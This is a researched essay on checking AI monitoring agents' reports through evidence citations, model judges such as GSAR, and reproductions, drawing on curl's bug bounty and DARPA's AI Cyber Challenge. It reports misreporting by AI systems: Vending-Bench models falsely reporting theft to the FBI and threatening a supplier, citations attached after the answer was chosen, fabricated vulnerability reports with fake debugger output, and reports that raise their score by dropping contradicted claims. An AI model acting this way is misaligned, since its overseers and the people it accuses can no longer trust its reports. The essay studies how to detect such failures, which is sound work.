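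The conflict check rejects a passage if it lacks a number, name or date from the claim, or if it contains a listed opposite, such as "closed" where the claim has "opened". With the last policy, false acceptances fell by more than three quarters and the agent solved slightly more tasks in less time. It would be easy to credit the receipts with this, but Hu and colleagues also switched each part on and off separately:

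| Stopping rule | Conflict check | False acceptances without receipts | False acceptances with receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 28.76% | 28.76% |
| On | Off | 13.49% | 11.98% |
| Off | On | 9.12% | 7.45% |
| On | On | 7.58% | 6.17% |

Receipts alone changed neither false acceptances nor the share of tasks solved. Adding them to the other rules lowered false acceptances by a further 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The rules about which evidence the agent could accept accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

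This is the closest thing to a controlled test of a citation requirement, but it leaves the main question open. When Hu and colleagues tested receipts alone, the software wrote them in the background where the agent couldn't see them, so they could hardly have made the agent more careful. The two simpler receipt policies in the first table are more like a requirement, and false acceptances fell under both, by almost ten points when every claim-making action had a receipt. Hu and colleagues do not explain why these policies did better than background receipts. The tasks were also not monitoring tasks, so the results do not show whether an agent that has to cite its evidence raises fewer false alarms about a healthy system.

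The tests show that a valid receipt does little to guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues had people judge 384 pairs of claims and cited passages. Checking only whether the receipt was valid let through 93.75% of the unsupported claims.

Kaynar and colleagues ran another controlled comparison, using wrong answers that agents gave of their own accord after a tool failed. The agents did not have to provide citations. A program picked out the main values in the final answer, searched for them in the tool outputs, and recalculated totals. If no main value appeared in any output, or a total was wrong, the program sent the answer back to the agent, which could revise it once. In a fuller version, a language model also checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked.

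| Condition | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 17.3% | 45.6% |
| Instruction never to make up a value | 13.7% | 44.9% |
| Program checks the final answer | 13.4% | 54.7% |
| Program and language model check it | 10.8% | 56.3% |

The program reduced wrong answers by about as much as the one-clause instruction did, but correct answers rose only with the program. That rise may have come from the advice of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which watched the agents after an error and advised them as they worked, apparently in both of the checked conditions. Kaynar and colleagues did not report the effect of the final check without this help.

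The program did not help when the tool returned only part of the data, because the agent's total matched the rows it had received. In those cases, 40.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 38.3% without any check.

Asking a language model to judge whether an answer was made up worked badly. An early version of the system did this and sent back 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Kaynar and colleagues replaced the model's check with code because the model could not verify what it was judging.

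Checks written in code can also be unreliable. Gurram tested a program that withheld an answer if it contained a number missing from every tool output, or if the agent's tools had failed twice. With GPT-4o-mini, the program withheld answers to 186 tasks that Gurram could verify. Without the program, the same model had answered 100 of these tasks wrongly. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Chance differences between the two runs explain part of this shortfall, but the program also treated list numbers and parts of dates as results. An evidence record with separate fields avoids that problem because the gate doesn't have to infer which numbers in a report are claims.

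## Checking that the evidence supports the claim

A report can cite a genuine record and still misread it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business and paid a fixed fee of $2 a day. One run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, ended in a report to the FBI.

The model had failed to stock its machine because it assumed that its orders had already arrived. It also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without a sale, so it sent out emails announcing that it was closing. The emails changed nothing in the simulation, which went on charging the fee. The model then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". (The email, like the business, was part of the simulation.)

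The charge itself was real within the simulation. Under a citation requirement, the model could have attached a record like this one:

```
Claim       Someone is stealing money from the business account.
Source      business account
Identifier  daily fee
Window      the day after the closure notice
Query       charges to the account
Output      -$2 daily fee
```

A gate that checked only whether the record was genuine would have found every field correct and passed the report. The record shows that $2 left the account, but not whether anyone was entitled to take it.

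Splitting the report into separate claims would have helped, because the accusation depends on the business having closed. The only evidence of the closure was the model's own email, which a list of accepted sources would exclude. Running the same query over earlier days would have returned the same fee. The model later listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still "under attack". These add up to the $500 it started with, so it seems to have counted every fee since the first day as theft, including those from before the closure.

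### Four failures of support

A genuine record can fail to support a claim in at least four ways. The online shop again supplies the examples:

| Failure | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is irrelevant | The agent reports a checkout failure and cites an error from the search page | Comparing the service and time in the record with those in the claim |
| The agent misreads the record | The agent reports a growing queue of payments and cites figures that fall from 900 to 300 | Comparing the claim with the values |
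| The agent leaves out contrary data | The agent reports that the payment servers are overloaded and cites the one busy server out of ten | Running the same query for all ten servers |
| The agent presents a correlation as a cause | The agent blames the errors on a backup that began in the same minute | Checking whether errors also rose during other backups |

A checker can tell that a record is irrelevant or misread from the claim and the record alone, but it needs data that the agent did not cite to detect omitted data or a false cause. The report to the FBI belongs mainly in the third row, since the earlier fees would have shown that nothing unusual had happened.

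Misreading caused many of the failed runs in Vending-Bench. Suppliers confirmed each order by email with an expected delivery date. The agents assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, but deliveries sometimes came later in the day. An agent could have cited the email and given the correct date, yet still falsely claimed that the goods were there. Kim and colleagues also found that misreading was the most common failure in root cause analysis. A program can catch some misreadings if the agent has to state its claim in a fixed form, such as "queue length, rising, 300 to 900", but it can't easily do so if the claim is a sentence about what an email means.

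In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without sending the goods. It had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It then emailed the supplier every day with growing demands, and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50, including $154 for 77 days of the daily fee. The arithmetic is right, so a gate that recalculated the totals would have found no fault. The model never checked its stock again after the goods arrived, so it had no contrary data to hide. A gate could have found the goods by rerunning the stock query when the model filed its accusation.

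In a second run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly observed that sales were poor but wrongly attributed this to the machine's location, and it began looking into permits for a new site. The actual cause was that it had not understood how to stock the machine. Sales records alone could not have established the cause. The model would have had to fill the machine and see whether sales rose.

### Citations added after the answer

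An agent can settle on an answer first and then attach a record that seems to match. Researchers have studied this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program retrieves a few passages of text and the model answers a question from them with citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the behaviour post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a passage that says so without having used it, and the citation will look the same as a faithful one.

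Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no information, so a model that cites what it uses should have ignored it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if it had been cited for something else.

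Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with those for unaltered passages. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

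The citation moved to a previously uncited passage for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Because the rate varies this much, a result from one set is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. None of these sets contains telemetry.

The comparison with unaltered passages mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited 79 to 90% of these after the change, but it had cited all of them before. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe this stricter count, but they did not run a comparison with unaltered passages. The two experiments also used different models, phrases and scoring, so the drop from 57% to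 14% does not show that models have improved.

Khan and Bhuyan raise a more innocent explanation for the moved citations, which is that a model that has to answer from the passages may cite one simply because it now contains the words. They did not check individual cases by hand to rule this out. Even so, a citation that moves with four copied words is weak evidence that the model understood the passage. In the shop, thousands of log lines contain "payment" and "timed out", and most of them have nothing to do with any particular fault.

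Evidence from inside a model also suggests that it cites by shallow matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which parts of the model affected whether it added a citation. This depended more on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document than on the model's internal representation of the answer. When they amplified the relevant parts by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed, but the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least in this small model on questions about single facts.

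Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from the passages. They replaced a number, often a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that gave the original number had relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, even though no passage still contained the original number.

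The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the number in the passages and the one it remembered, and added that the source seemed to be wrong. This is more useful than giving either number alone, because a monitoring agent that did it could alert an engineer to a faulty counter.

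Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with an entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance, and neither did three others. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim. That explanation makes sense for ordinary citations but not for their test, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the passages, while 96.5% of the cited answers that used the passages matched the one they cited. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model gave the mismatched answers higher scores on average (0.33 against 0.21). A gate should therefore compare numbers with ordinary code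 before using any model to judge support.

Training agents to answer correctly does not seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. Some of the agents' rates were slightly lower than the original model's, but these decreases could all be due to chance. One agent moved its citations more often on web text (5.9% of claims against 2.9%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The test could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument, because the reward did not depend on citing the right passage.

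A monitoring agent can learn from its training what usually causes timeouts, but not the current state of a server. If the record it cites supports its claim, an engineer can act on the report no matter how the agent arrived at it. But an agent that has already chosen a cause may miss contrary data. Developers could check for this by adapting the test with false numbers. In the shop example, they could replace the 5.8% error rate at 14:05 and the high values after it with normal ones in a stored copy of the telemetry, then run the agent again. If it still reported a rise, the metric had not influenced the report.

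### How GSAR scores a report

Code can compare numbers and names, but it cannot easily decide whether a log line supports a claim about a cause. Some systems leave this to a model judge, a second language model that compares the claims with the evidence. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes such a judge for agents that diagnose incidents. Each claim in a report has three parts: its text, its type of evidence (for example, a tool result or an inference), and references to the tool outputs or other data behind it.

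The judge reads the report together with all the tool outputs, including those that the report does not cite. It can therefore notice contrary data that the agent retrieved and ignored, but not data that the agent never requested. It sorts the claims into four classes:

- grounded (G), if the evidence supports the claim
- ungrounded (U), if nothing supports it
- contradicted (X), if the evidence conflicts with it
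- complementary (K), if it adds a valid alternative view that does not conflict with the grounded claims

A formula then turns these classes into a score between 0 and 1:

S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρW(X) + W(K))

W is the total weight of the claims in a class. By default, a claim that matches a tool output has a weight of 1 and an inference has a weight of 0.6. The factor ρ (0.5 by default) sets how much contradicted claims count against the report. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes ahead. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the text without running more tools. Below 0.65, the agents revise their plan and gather new evidence, at most twice by default. If the score is still too low after that, the report goes out with a warning.

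Suppose the shop's agent reports the following about the payment deployment:

| Claim | Evidence type | Class | Contribution to the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout errors rose at 14:05 | Tool | Grounded | 1 |
| Payment version 2.8.1 went live at 14:04 | Tool | Grounded | 1 |
| Payment requests began timing out at 14:05 | Tool | Grounded | 1 |
| The deployment caused the errors | Inference | Ungrounded | 0.6 |
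| Only version 2.8.1 is failing | Tool | Contradicted | 0.5 |

The score is 3 / 4.1 = 0.73, so the report goes back for rewriting. If the rewritten version leaves out the last claim, the score rises to 3 / 3.6 = 0.83 and the report passes. Removing that false claim improves the report, but it still gives the deployment as the cause. It also omits that the old software version was failing too, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

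Kamelhar proves in an appendix that leaving out contradicted claims raises the score. He says the formula prevents this by counting contradicted claims in the denominator, but it can count only the claims still in the report, so omitting them still raises the score. In his worked example, which scores 0.76, he recommends a rewrite that "drops or softens" one ungrounded and one contradicted claim. Dropping both would raise the score to 1 without any new evidence. A gate could avoid this by keeping the judge's first list of contradicted claims and requiring the agent to state in the new version what happened to each.

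The default value of ρ also has the odd effect that a false claim lowers the score less than an unsupported claim of the same type. The judge found evidence against the last claim, and the score is 0.73. If it had found no evidence about version 2.8.1, the claim would have been ungrounded and the score would have been 3 / 4.6 = 0.65. The developer can remove this difference by setting ρ to 1.

### Inferences and rival explanations in the score

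Kamelhar gives inferences a lower weight so that agents cannot substitute them for observations. This does not work if every claim is grounded. A report with five grounded inferences scores 3 / 3 = 1, the same as a report with five grounded tool results, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The paper's main text says that replacing a tool result with an inference "strictly decreases" the score, but the proof in the appendix adds the necessary condition that the report also contain an ungrounded or contradicted claim.

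The lower weight makes it easier for an unsupported inference to pass. After the contradicted claim is removed, the shop's report has three tool results and one unsupported cause. With equal weights it would score 3 / 4 = 0.75 and go back for another rewrite. With a weight of 0.6 for the inference, it scores 0.83 and passes, although the cause is the part an engineer is most likely to act on. An average over all claims suits a summary in which every sentence matters about equally. For an incident report, it seems safer to judge the cause separately and file it as a suspicion if it lacks support.

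Complementary claims pose a similar problem. Kamelhar's example is a slowdown that coincides with a region-wide network event and an overloaded processor on one machine. The two observations don't contradict each other, so both count in the report's favour. Both may be worth mentioning, but neither shows what caused the slowdown. If the shop's judge treated the deployment theory as a complementary finding, with the default weight of 0.85, even the original report with its false claim would score 3.85 / 4.35 = 0.89 and pass.

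### How GSAR performed on encyclopedia claims

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, not on incident data. FEVER is a collection of short claims that people labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from the evidence. Checking one of these claims usually takes only a sentence or two of evidence, and it does not require reading a metric or working out the order of events.

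For the most relevant test, he had a model write short summaries about 200 FEVER claims. The instructions told it to include at least one supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support, and one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. Four models acted as judges:

| Judge | Passed | Sent back for rewriting | Sent back for new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 |
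| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 |

If the summaries followed the instructions, each contained an unsupported claim. GPT-5.4 nevertheless passed about two thirds of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 12%. A pass is not always the judge's mistake, because the formula can pass a summary even when the judge has correctly marked one claim as ungrounded. The judges may also have read different summaries, since each run seems to have generated its own. Still, if a company switches judges, the share of its reports that pass could change several-fold.

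Equal weights lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Kamelhar takes this as evidence for using different weights. But these summaries contained deliberate errors, so a higher score is not obviously better. Equal weights would be expected to lower the score if a low weight had reduced the penalty for unsupported inferences.

In a simpler test, the judges each classified 1,000 single claims and marked only 31 to 37% of the refuted ones as contradicted. These figures overstate the problem, because they also count a refuted claim labelled ungrounded as a miss. The set-up may also have lowered the scores. Kamelhar stored the claims in the same database as the evidence and gave the judge the five entries closest to each claim. Unless the search excluded the claim itself, the judge may have received a false claim as evidence for itself, much as the agents in the AI Village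 treated their own notes as facts.

Kamelhar also compared GSAR with two existing tools on 200 claims. RAGAS, with GPT-5.4 as its judge, gave a low score to 63% of the refuted claims. HHEM, a small classifier trained on FEVER itself, caught all of them. GSAR, also with GPT-5.4 as its judge, marked 24% as contradicted. He points out that the comparison favours the other tools because they have only one way to reject a claim, while GSAR can call it either contradicted or ungrounded. The objection is fair, but it also means the comparison cannot show whether GSAR checks support better than they do.

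The complementary class had a large effect with one judge, Claude Opus 4.7. In a run of 200 single claims, it passed 100, but only 18 when Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded. He sees this as the strongest argument for having the class. However, most of the difference came from claims that FEVER's annotators could not decide from the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 placed 44% of those in the complementary class, where they counted as support. In a monitoring gate, the support check should stop such claims because they lack enough evidence.

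### How model judges go wrong

Judges can disagree about what counts as evidence. GPT-5.4 often accepted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, so summaries that also contained invented claims received high scores. When Kamelhar asked Claude Opus 4.7 to grade 50 of these summaries separately, it gave them an average of 1.5 out of 5. Its grades and the GSAR scores had a rank correlation of −0.24, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The sample is too small to show that the true correlation is negative, but it shows no sign that better summaries received higher scores. The two models agreed on whether to pass a summary 48% of the time.

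On single claims the correlation was 0.53, so the judge did better when there was less to check. The correlation fell to 0.25 when Kamelhar gave the grader different instructions, but with 50 claims the drop could be due to chance. He used a model as the grader because he had no human ratings, so the results show only how far two models agree and can't establish which was right.

Statements about missing evidence matter a great deal in monitoring. "The logs contain no database errors" may be true and well supported but can still appear next to an invented cause. A judge that gives credit for such statements rewards an agent for padding its report with things it did not find. GSAR gives these statements a default weight of 0.7. Kamelhar suggests lowering the weight if a company wants stricter results, but the judge would still have to detect the invented cause.

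He also recommends using different models to write and judge a report, because a model judging its own work may miss the same errors it made when writing. This is plausible, although he infers it from the differences between judges. Compound sentences also cause errors, because a judge that must assign one class to a mixture of observation and inference will get part of it wrong. The agent should split such sentences first, as in the worked example of the payment deployment.

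Model judges can also reject good work. The judge that Kaynar and colleagues abandoned had sent back almost as many correct answers as wrong ones, and the models that Jin and Chen tested often rejected correct code. In a monitoring agent, a wrongful rejection may delay or suppress a report of a real failure, so developers should measure both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections on reports from their own system.

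Sometimes the judge does not run at all. During the tests with 1,000 claims, a login problem cut off access to the models, and in four runs the software silently switched to a simple set of rules. The different "judges" then agreed because the same rules had produced their verdicts. Kamelhar noticed this only when he found identical patterns in the stored verdicts. A gate should therefore record which judge produced each verdict and hold back reports when that judge is unavailable.

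## Requiring a reproduction in vulnerability reports

A model judge can only compare a claim with data that someone has already collected. A more direct way to test a claim about a software flaw is often to trigger the flaw again. People who report security vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) often attach a reproduction, which is an input or small test program that triggers the flaw. The recipient runs it on their own copy of the software to see whether the flaw occurs.

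Requiring a reproduction is stricter than requiring a source, a query and its output. Suppose someone reports that a program crashes when it opens a file with a very long name. They could correctly cite the line of code that handles file names, but the program might reject long names before it reaches that line. Opening such a file shows whether the program crashes, even if neither the reporter nor the reviewer fully understands the code.

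### Invented reports to curl

curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real, according to Stenberg, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

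By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's submissions were what Stenberg (2025) calls AI slop in *Death by a thousand slops*. Only about 5% were genuine, and most of the rest were bad reports that nobody could clearly attribute to AI. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. A report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours, in most cases to establish that there was nothing to fix.

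One of these reports, from May 2025, described an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg explained that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. He said he had wasted far too much time on it.

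That month Stenberg began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and warned those who said yes to expect follow-up questions. He also announced instant bans for slop. He wrote in the announcement that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

None of this worked for long. Brockmeier reports that people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People the team banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The demands all concerned the reporter rather than the flaw, and someone who sends an invented report can just as easily lie about how they wrote it.

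In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that bounty payments would stop on 31 January 2026. By then the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He wanted to remove the incentive to make things up, which is similar to the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe for exams. The smallest bounty was $500, so a report with a 1% chance of success was worth at least $5 on average, and writing it with an AI tool took almost no effort.

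### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 slop was no longer a problem and 15 to 16% of reports again described real vulnerabilities. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

It is hard to say how much the end of the bounty contributed. Early in February Stenberg thought it might make little difference. Later he wrote that the flow had largely stopped, and then it doubled. The project had also moved its reports to GitHub and, in March, back to HackerOne. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools had more effect than curl's own rules.

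Two batches of findings from Anthropic's models show what a reproduction adds. In May 2026 the curl team received a report made with Claude Mythos that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The confirmation consisted of rereading the source code. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproductions. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, give the team's verdicts:

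| Batch | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Real bug, but no vulnerability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, source code reread | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, with reproductions | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Two of the five findings in the first batch described a real problem of some kind, compared with 41 of 45 in the second. One would expect this difference if requiring a reproduction weeds out faults that do not exist. But the first batch is very small, and the two scans may have used different models. The Mythos report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, so rereading the code can work well.

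The reproductions did much less to show that a fault was a security risk. Only 11% of the second batch were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. One finding was completely wrong even though it came with a reproduction, and the suggested repair would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

Stenberg now describes slop as practically gone and says that AI tools often produce good reproductions, which used to be difficult for reporters. His team's work has not become easier, though. It took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports, and since 26 October it has asked people to submit the less serious ones in public so that others can help assess them. An invented report takes a few hours to handle, and a real one also needs a fix and often a public advisory. Some of that work is clearly worthwhile.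 In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced an early release because of one flaw, which is among the three that the project has rated high since 2021.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored proofs

The curl team could ask for reproductions but had to judge the reports itself. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made reproduction part of the scoring in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Seven teams entered automated systems that tried to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The organisers had planted most of these vulnerabilities. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025.

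A system earned points for finding a vulnerability only if it submitted a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that made the software crash. Trail of Bits, the company that came second, explains in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that PoVs were the foundation of the scoring because they show that a flaw can be triggered. Under the official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), a PoV earned 2 × τ points if the crash was reproducible and nothing if it was not. The factor τ fell from 1 to 0.5 over the time allowed, to reward speed. A working repair earned 6 × τ points, and systems could earn more by assessing bug reports and matching PoVs with repairs.

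The organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. A PoV that did not reproduce counted as inaccurate. A second PoV for the same flaw earned nothing extra, but it did not lower r as long as it worked. The formula gives these values:

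| Accurate submissions (r) | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.3439 | 66% |

The penalty is mild until most submissions are wrong. Ignoring the time factor, a system that has submitted ten PoVs, of which eight worked, scores 16 × 0.9984 = 15.97. Another PoV would lower the score to 15.91 if it failed and raise it to 17.98 if it worked, so submitting it raises the expected score whenever its chance of success is above about 3%. By comparison, in the exam that Kalai and colleagues propose with a threshold of 75%, answering would raise the expected score only if the answer were more than 75% likely to be right.

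The competition could be this lenient because a PoV is hard to guess. An invented flaw will almost never crash the program, so it earns nothing, however convincing the description is. If a company scored its monitoring agent with the same multiplier but gave points for any plausible report, the agent would still score highest by reporting nearly everything.

Team Atlanta, which won, checked its repairs against PoVs and reached 91.27% accuracy, for a multiplier of 0.9999. Theori, in third place, analysed the code without ever running it and reached 44.4%, for a multiplier of about 0.90. (The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so these overall figures are only illustrations.) But Theori also produced three correct repairs without a PoV, which the rules allowed. Requiring a reproduction in every case would have excluded them.

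According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a repair had to withstand the crashing inputs that all the teams had found. Otherwise, a system could have blocked one input and left the flaw in place. An engineer who resends a failed request after a repair and sees it succeed should be similarly careful before closing the incident.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43. Those repairs cover 68% of the planted vulnerabilities and 80% of the ones found, although DARPA in one place describes the 68% as a share of those found. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The announcement does not give the number of PoVs that failed to reproduce, so the results show that the systems could still make real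 discoveries under the requirement, but not how many false ones it stopped.

### Forty-five agents and an arbiter

Agents can also validate findings by checking each other's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were both new and valid. The arbiter accepted 266 findings from agents running Claude Mythos Preview and 41 from agents running Claude Opus 4.8.

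For comparison, the researchers had Mythos Preview agents independently search assigned parts of the code, and these found 21 vulnerabilities. The cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their findings came from code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per finding was about the same. Only 12 findings appeared in both sets. This small overlap could mean that the two methods complement each other, as Anthropic concludes, but it could also occur if some findings were false.

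Anthropic does not report that humans confirmed the 266 findings or that anyone reproduced them, so 266 is only the number of findings that one model accepted from others. If maintainers confirmed these findings at the rate the curl team confirmed the OSS Scanner's, about 30 would be vulnerabilities. The true figure could be much higher, since curl is unusually well tested and its team had just raised its standards, but the experiment does not show whether it is.

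A reproduction is stronger evidence than a second model's verdict because whether a program crashes does not depend on how any model reads the code. A second model may make the same mistake as the first. In another experiment from the same article, 18 of 30 agents built on one model independently chose the same name for their version of the code, and Anthropic warns that if one agent decides badly, many others probably will too.

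The arbiter may still have been useful. A crash doesn't show whether a finding is new, because that depends on what others have already reported. An arbiter could also sort findings so that people reproduce the most promising ones first.

### Faults that a monitoring agent can reproduce

The rule carries over best to faults that depend on a particular request or setting. Suppose the online shop's agent suspects that checkout rejects British addresses because of a new validation setting. It can run the test on a separate copy of the shop:

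```
Claim      The new address check rejects postcodes that contain a space.
Test       Submit the same test order with the check on, then off
Expected   On: rejected     Off: accepted
Runs       5 with each setting
Result     On: 5 rejected   Off: 5 accepted
```

The gate can repeat the ten orders itself instead of relying on the reported result. The test is also better evidence of the cause than any log entry would be, because only one setting changed between the two groups of orders. The shop could test the suspected payment deployment the same way, even after the new version has replaced the old one everywhere.

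Requiring a reproduction would also catch errors like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported its own misclicks as bugs, because the supposed bug does not occur when someone else follows the same steps correctly.

Many problems that a monitoring agent reports are over before anyone can test them. If the network fails for four minutes at 14:03, a test order at 15:00 will go through, but that doesn't show whether the network was working at 14:03. Only the telemetry can support a report of a past failure. When a reproduction fails, the gate should therefore mark the fault as "not present now" and let the agent file it as a past event with citations alone.

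Reproducing an intermittent fault may take many attempts. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 test requests will all succeed. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the agent has to send 299 requests. These figures assume that the fault affects test requests as often as real ones, which it may not if it depends on how busy the shop is.

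Slow performance is even harder to reproduce because no clear line separates working from failing. When Stenberg set up speed tests for curl, he found most cloud computers unsuitable because other customers share them and conditions keep changing. He used his own machine instead, and his graphs show the lowest, median and highest result for each version of the code. An agent that reports a slowdown could do the same, since a single slow run is weak evidence.

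Testing a live system can also do harm. Contestants in the AI Cyber Challenge could safely crash their copies of the software, but a shop cannot let an agent overload its payment database to prove that the database fails under load. Even an ordinary test order might charge a card or reserve the last item in stock. Testing on a separate copy of the system avoids these harms, but the copy usually has less data and traffic than the real one, so some faults will not appear there. An agent that sends requests or changes settings also needs permissions that an agent reading telemetry does not, and it can cause an outage if it makes a mistake.

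### Staged and trivial reproductions

The HTTP/3 report to curl shows that a reporter can fake a reproduction by writing text that looks like test output. Recipients can guard against this by running the test themselves, as the AI Cyber Challenge organisers did. A gate that accepts the agent's own account of a reproduction still relies on what a model writes.

Running the test isn't always enough, because the test itself may be faulty. The shop's agent might send orders with an expired test card and conclude that checkout is broken. Its script will also fail every time the gate runs it. To catch this, the gate can run the same script on a version of the shop known to be healthy. If the script fails there too, the problem is probably in the script. In the postcode example, the orders with the check switched off serve this purpose.

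A reproduction can be genuine and correct but show a problem that affects nobody. Stenberg complains that AI models find strange combinations of curl's options that produce unexpected results but that real applications are unlikely to use. The curl team increasingly treats such findings as ordinary bugs, reasoning that a security advisory would create work for many people without protecting anyone. He notes that human reporters also misjudge when a bug is a vulnerability.

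A monitoring agent that earns credit for every reproducible fault could wake the shop's engineers over faults that no customer has encountered. It might discover that an order for 40,000 different items times out, and the gate would confirm this every time it ran the test. Before waking anyone, the gate should also require a telemetry record of a customer encountering the fault. Without one, the report can go on a list of bugs to fix later.

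## What a citation requirement costs in missed problems and false trust

A citation requirement that blocks invented reports will also block some true ones. The case for the requirement depends on real problems leaving records that the agent can find. If a problem leaves no record, or the agent can't find the record, engineers hear about the problem late or not at all. Reports that meet the requirement can also do harm, because people may trust a report more when it has citations, even if they never open them.

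### Faults that show up as missing data

Suppose the online shop's payment server loses power at 14:03. It cannot log its own failure, so a search for payment errors after 14:03 returns nothing, just as it would if the server were working normally. The sign of the fault is that the server's routine messages have stopped too.

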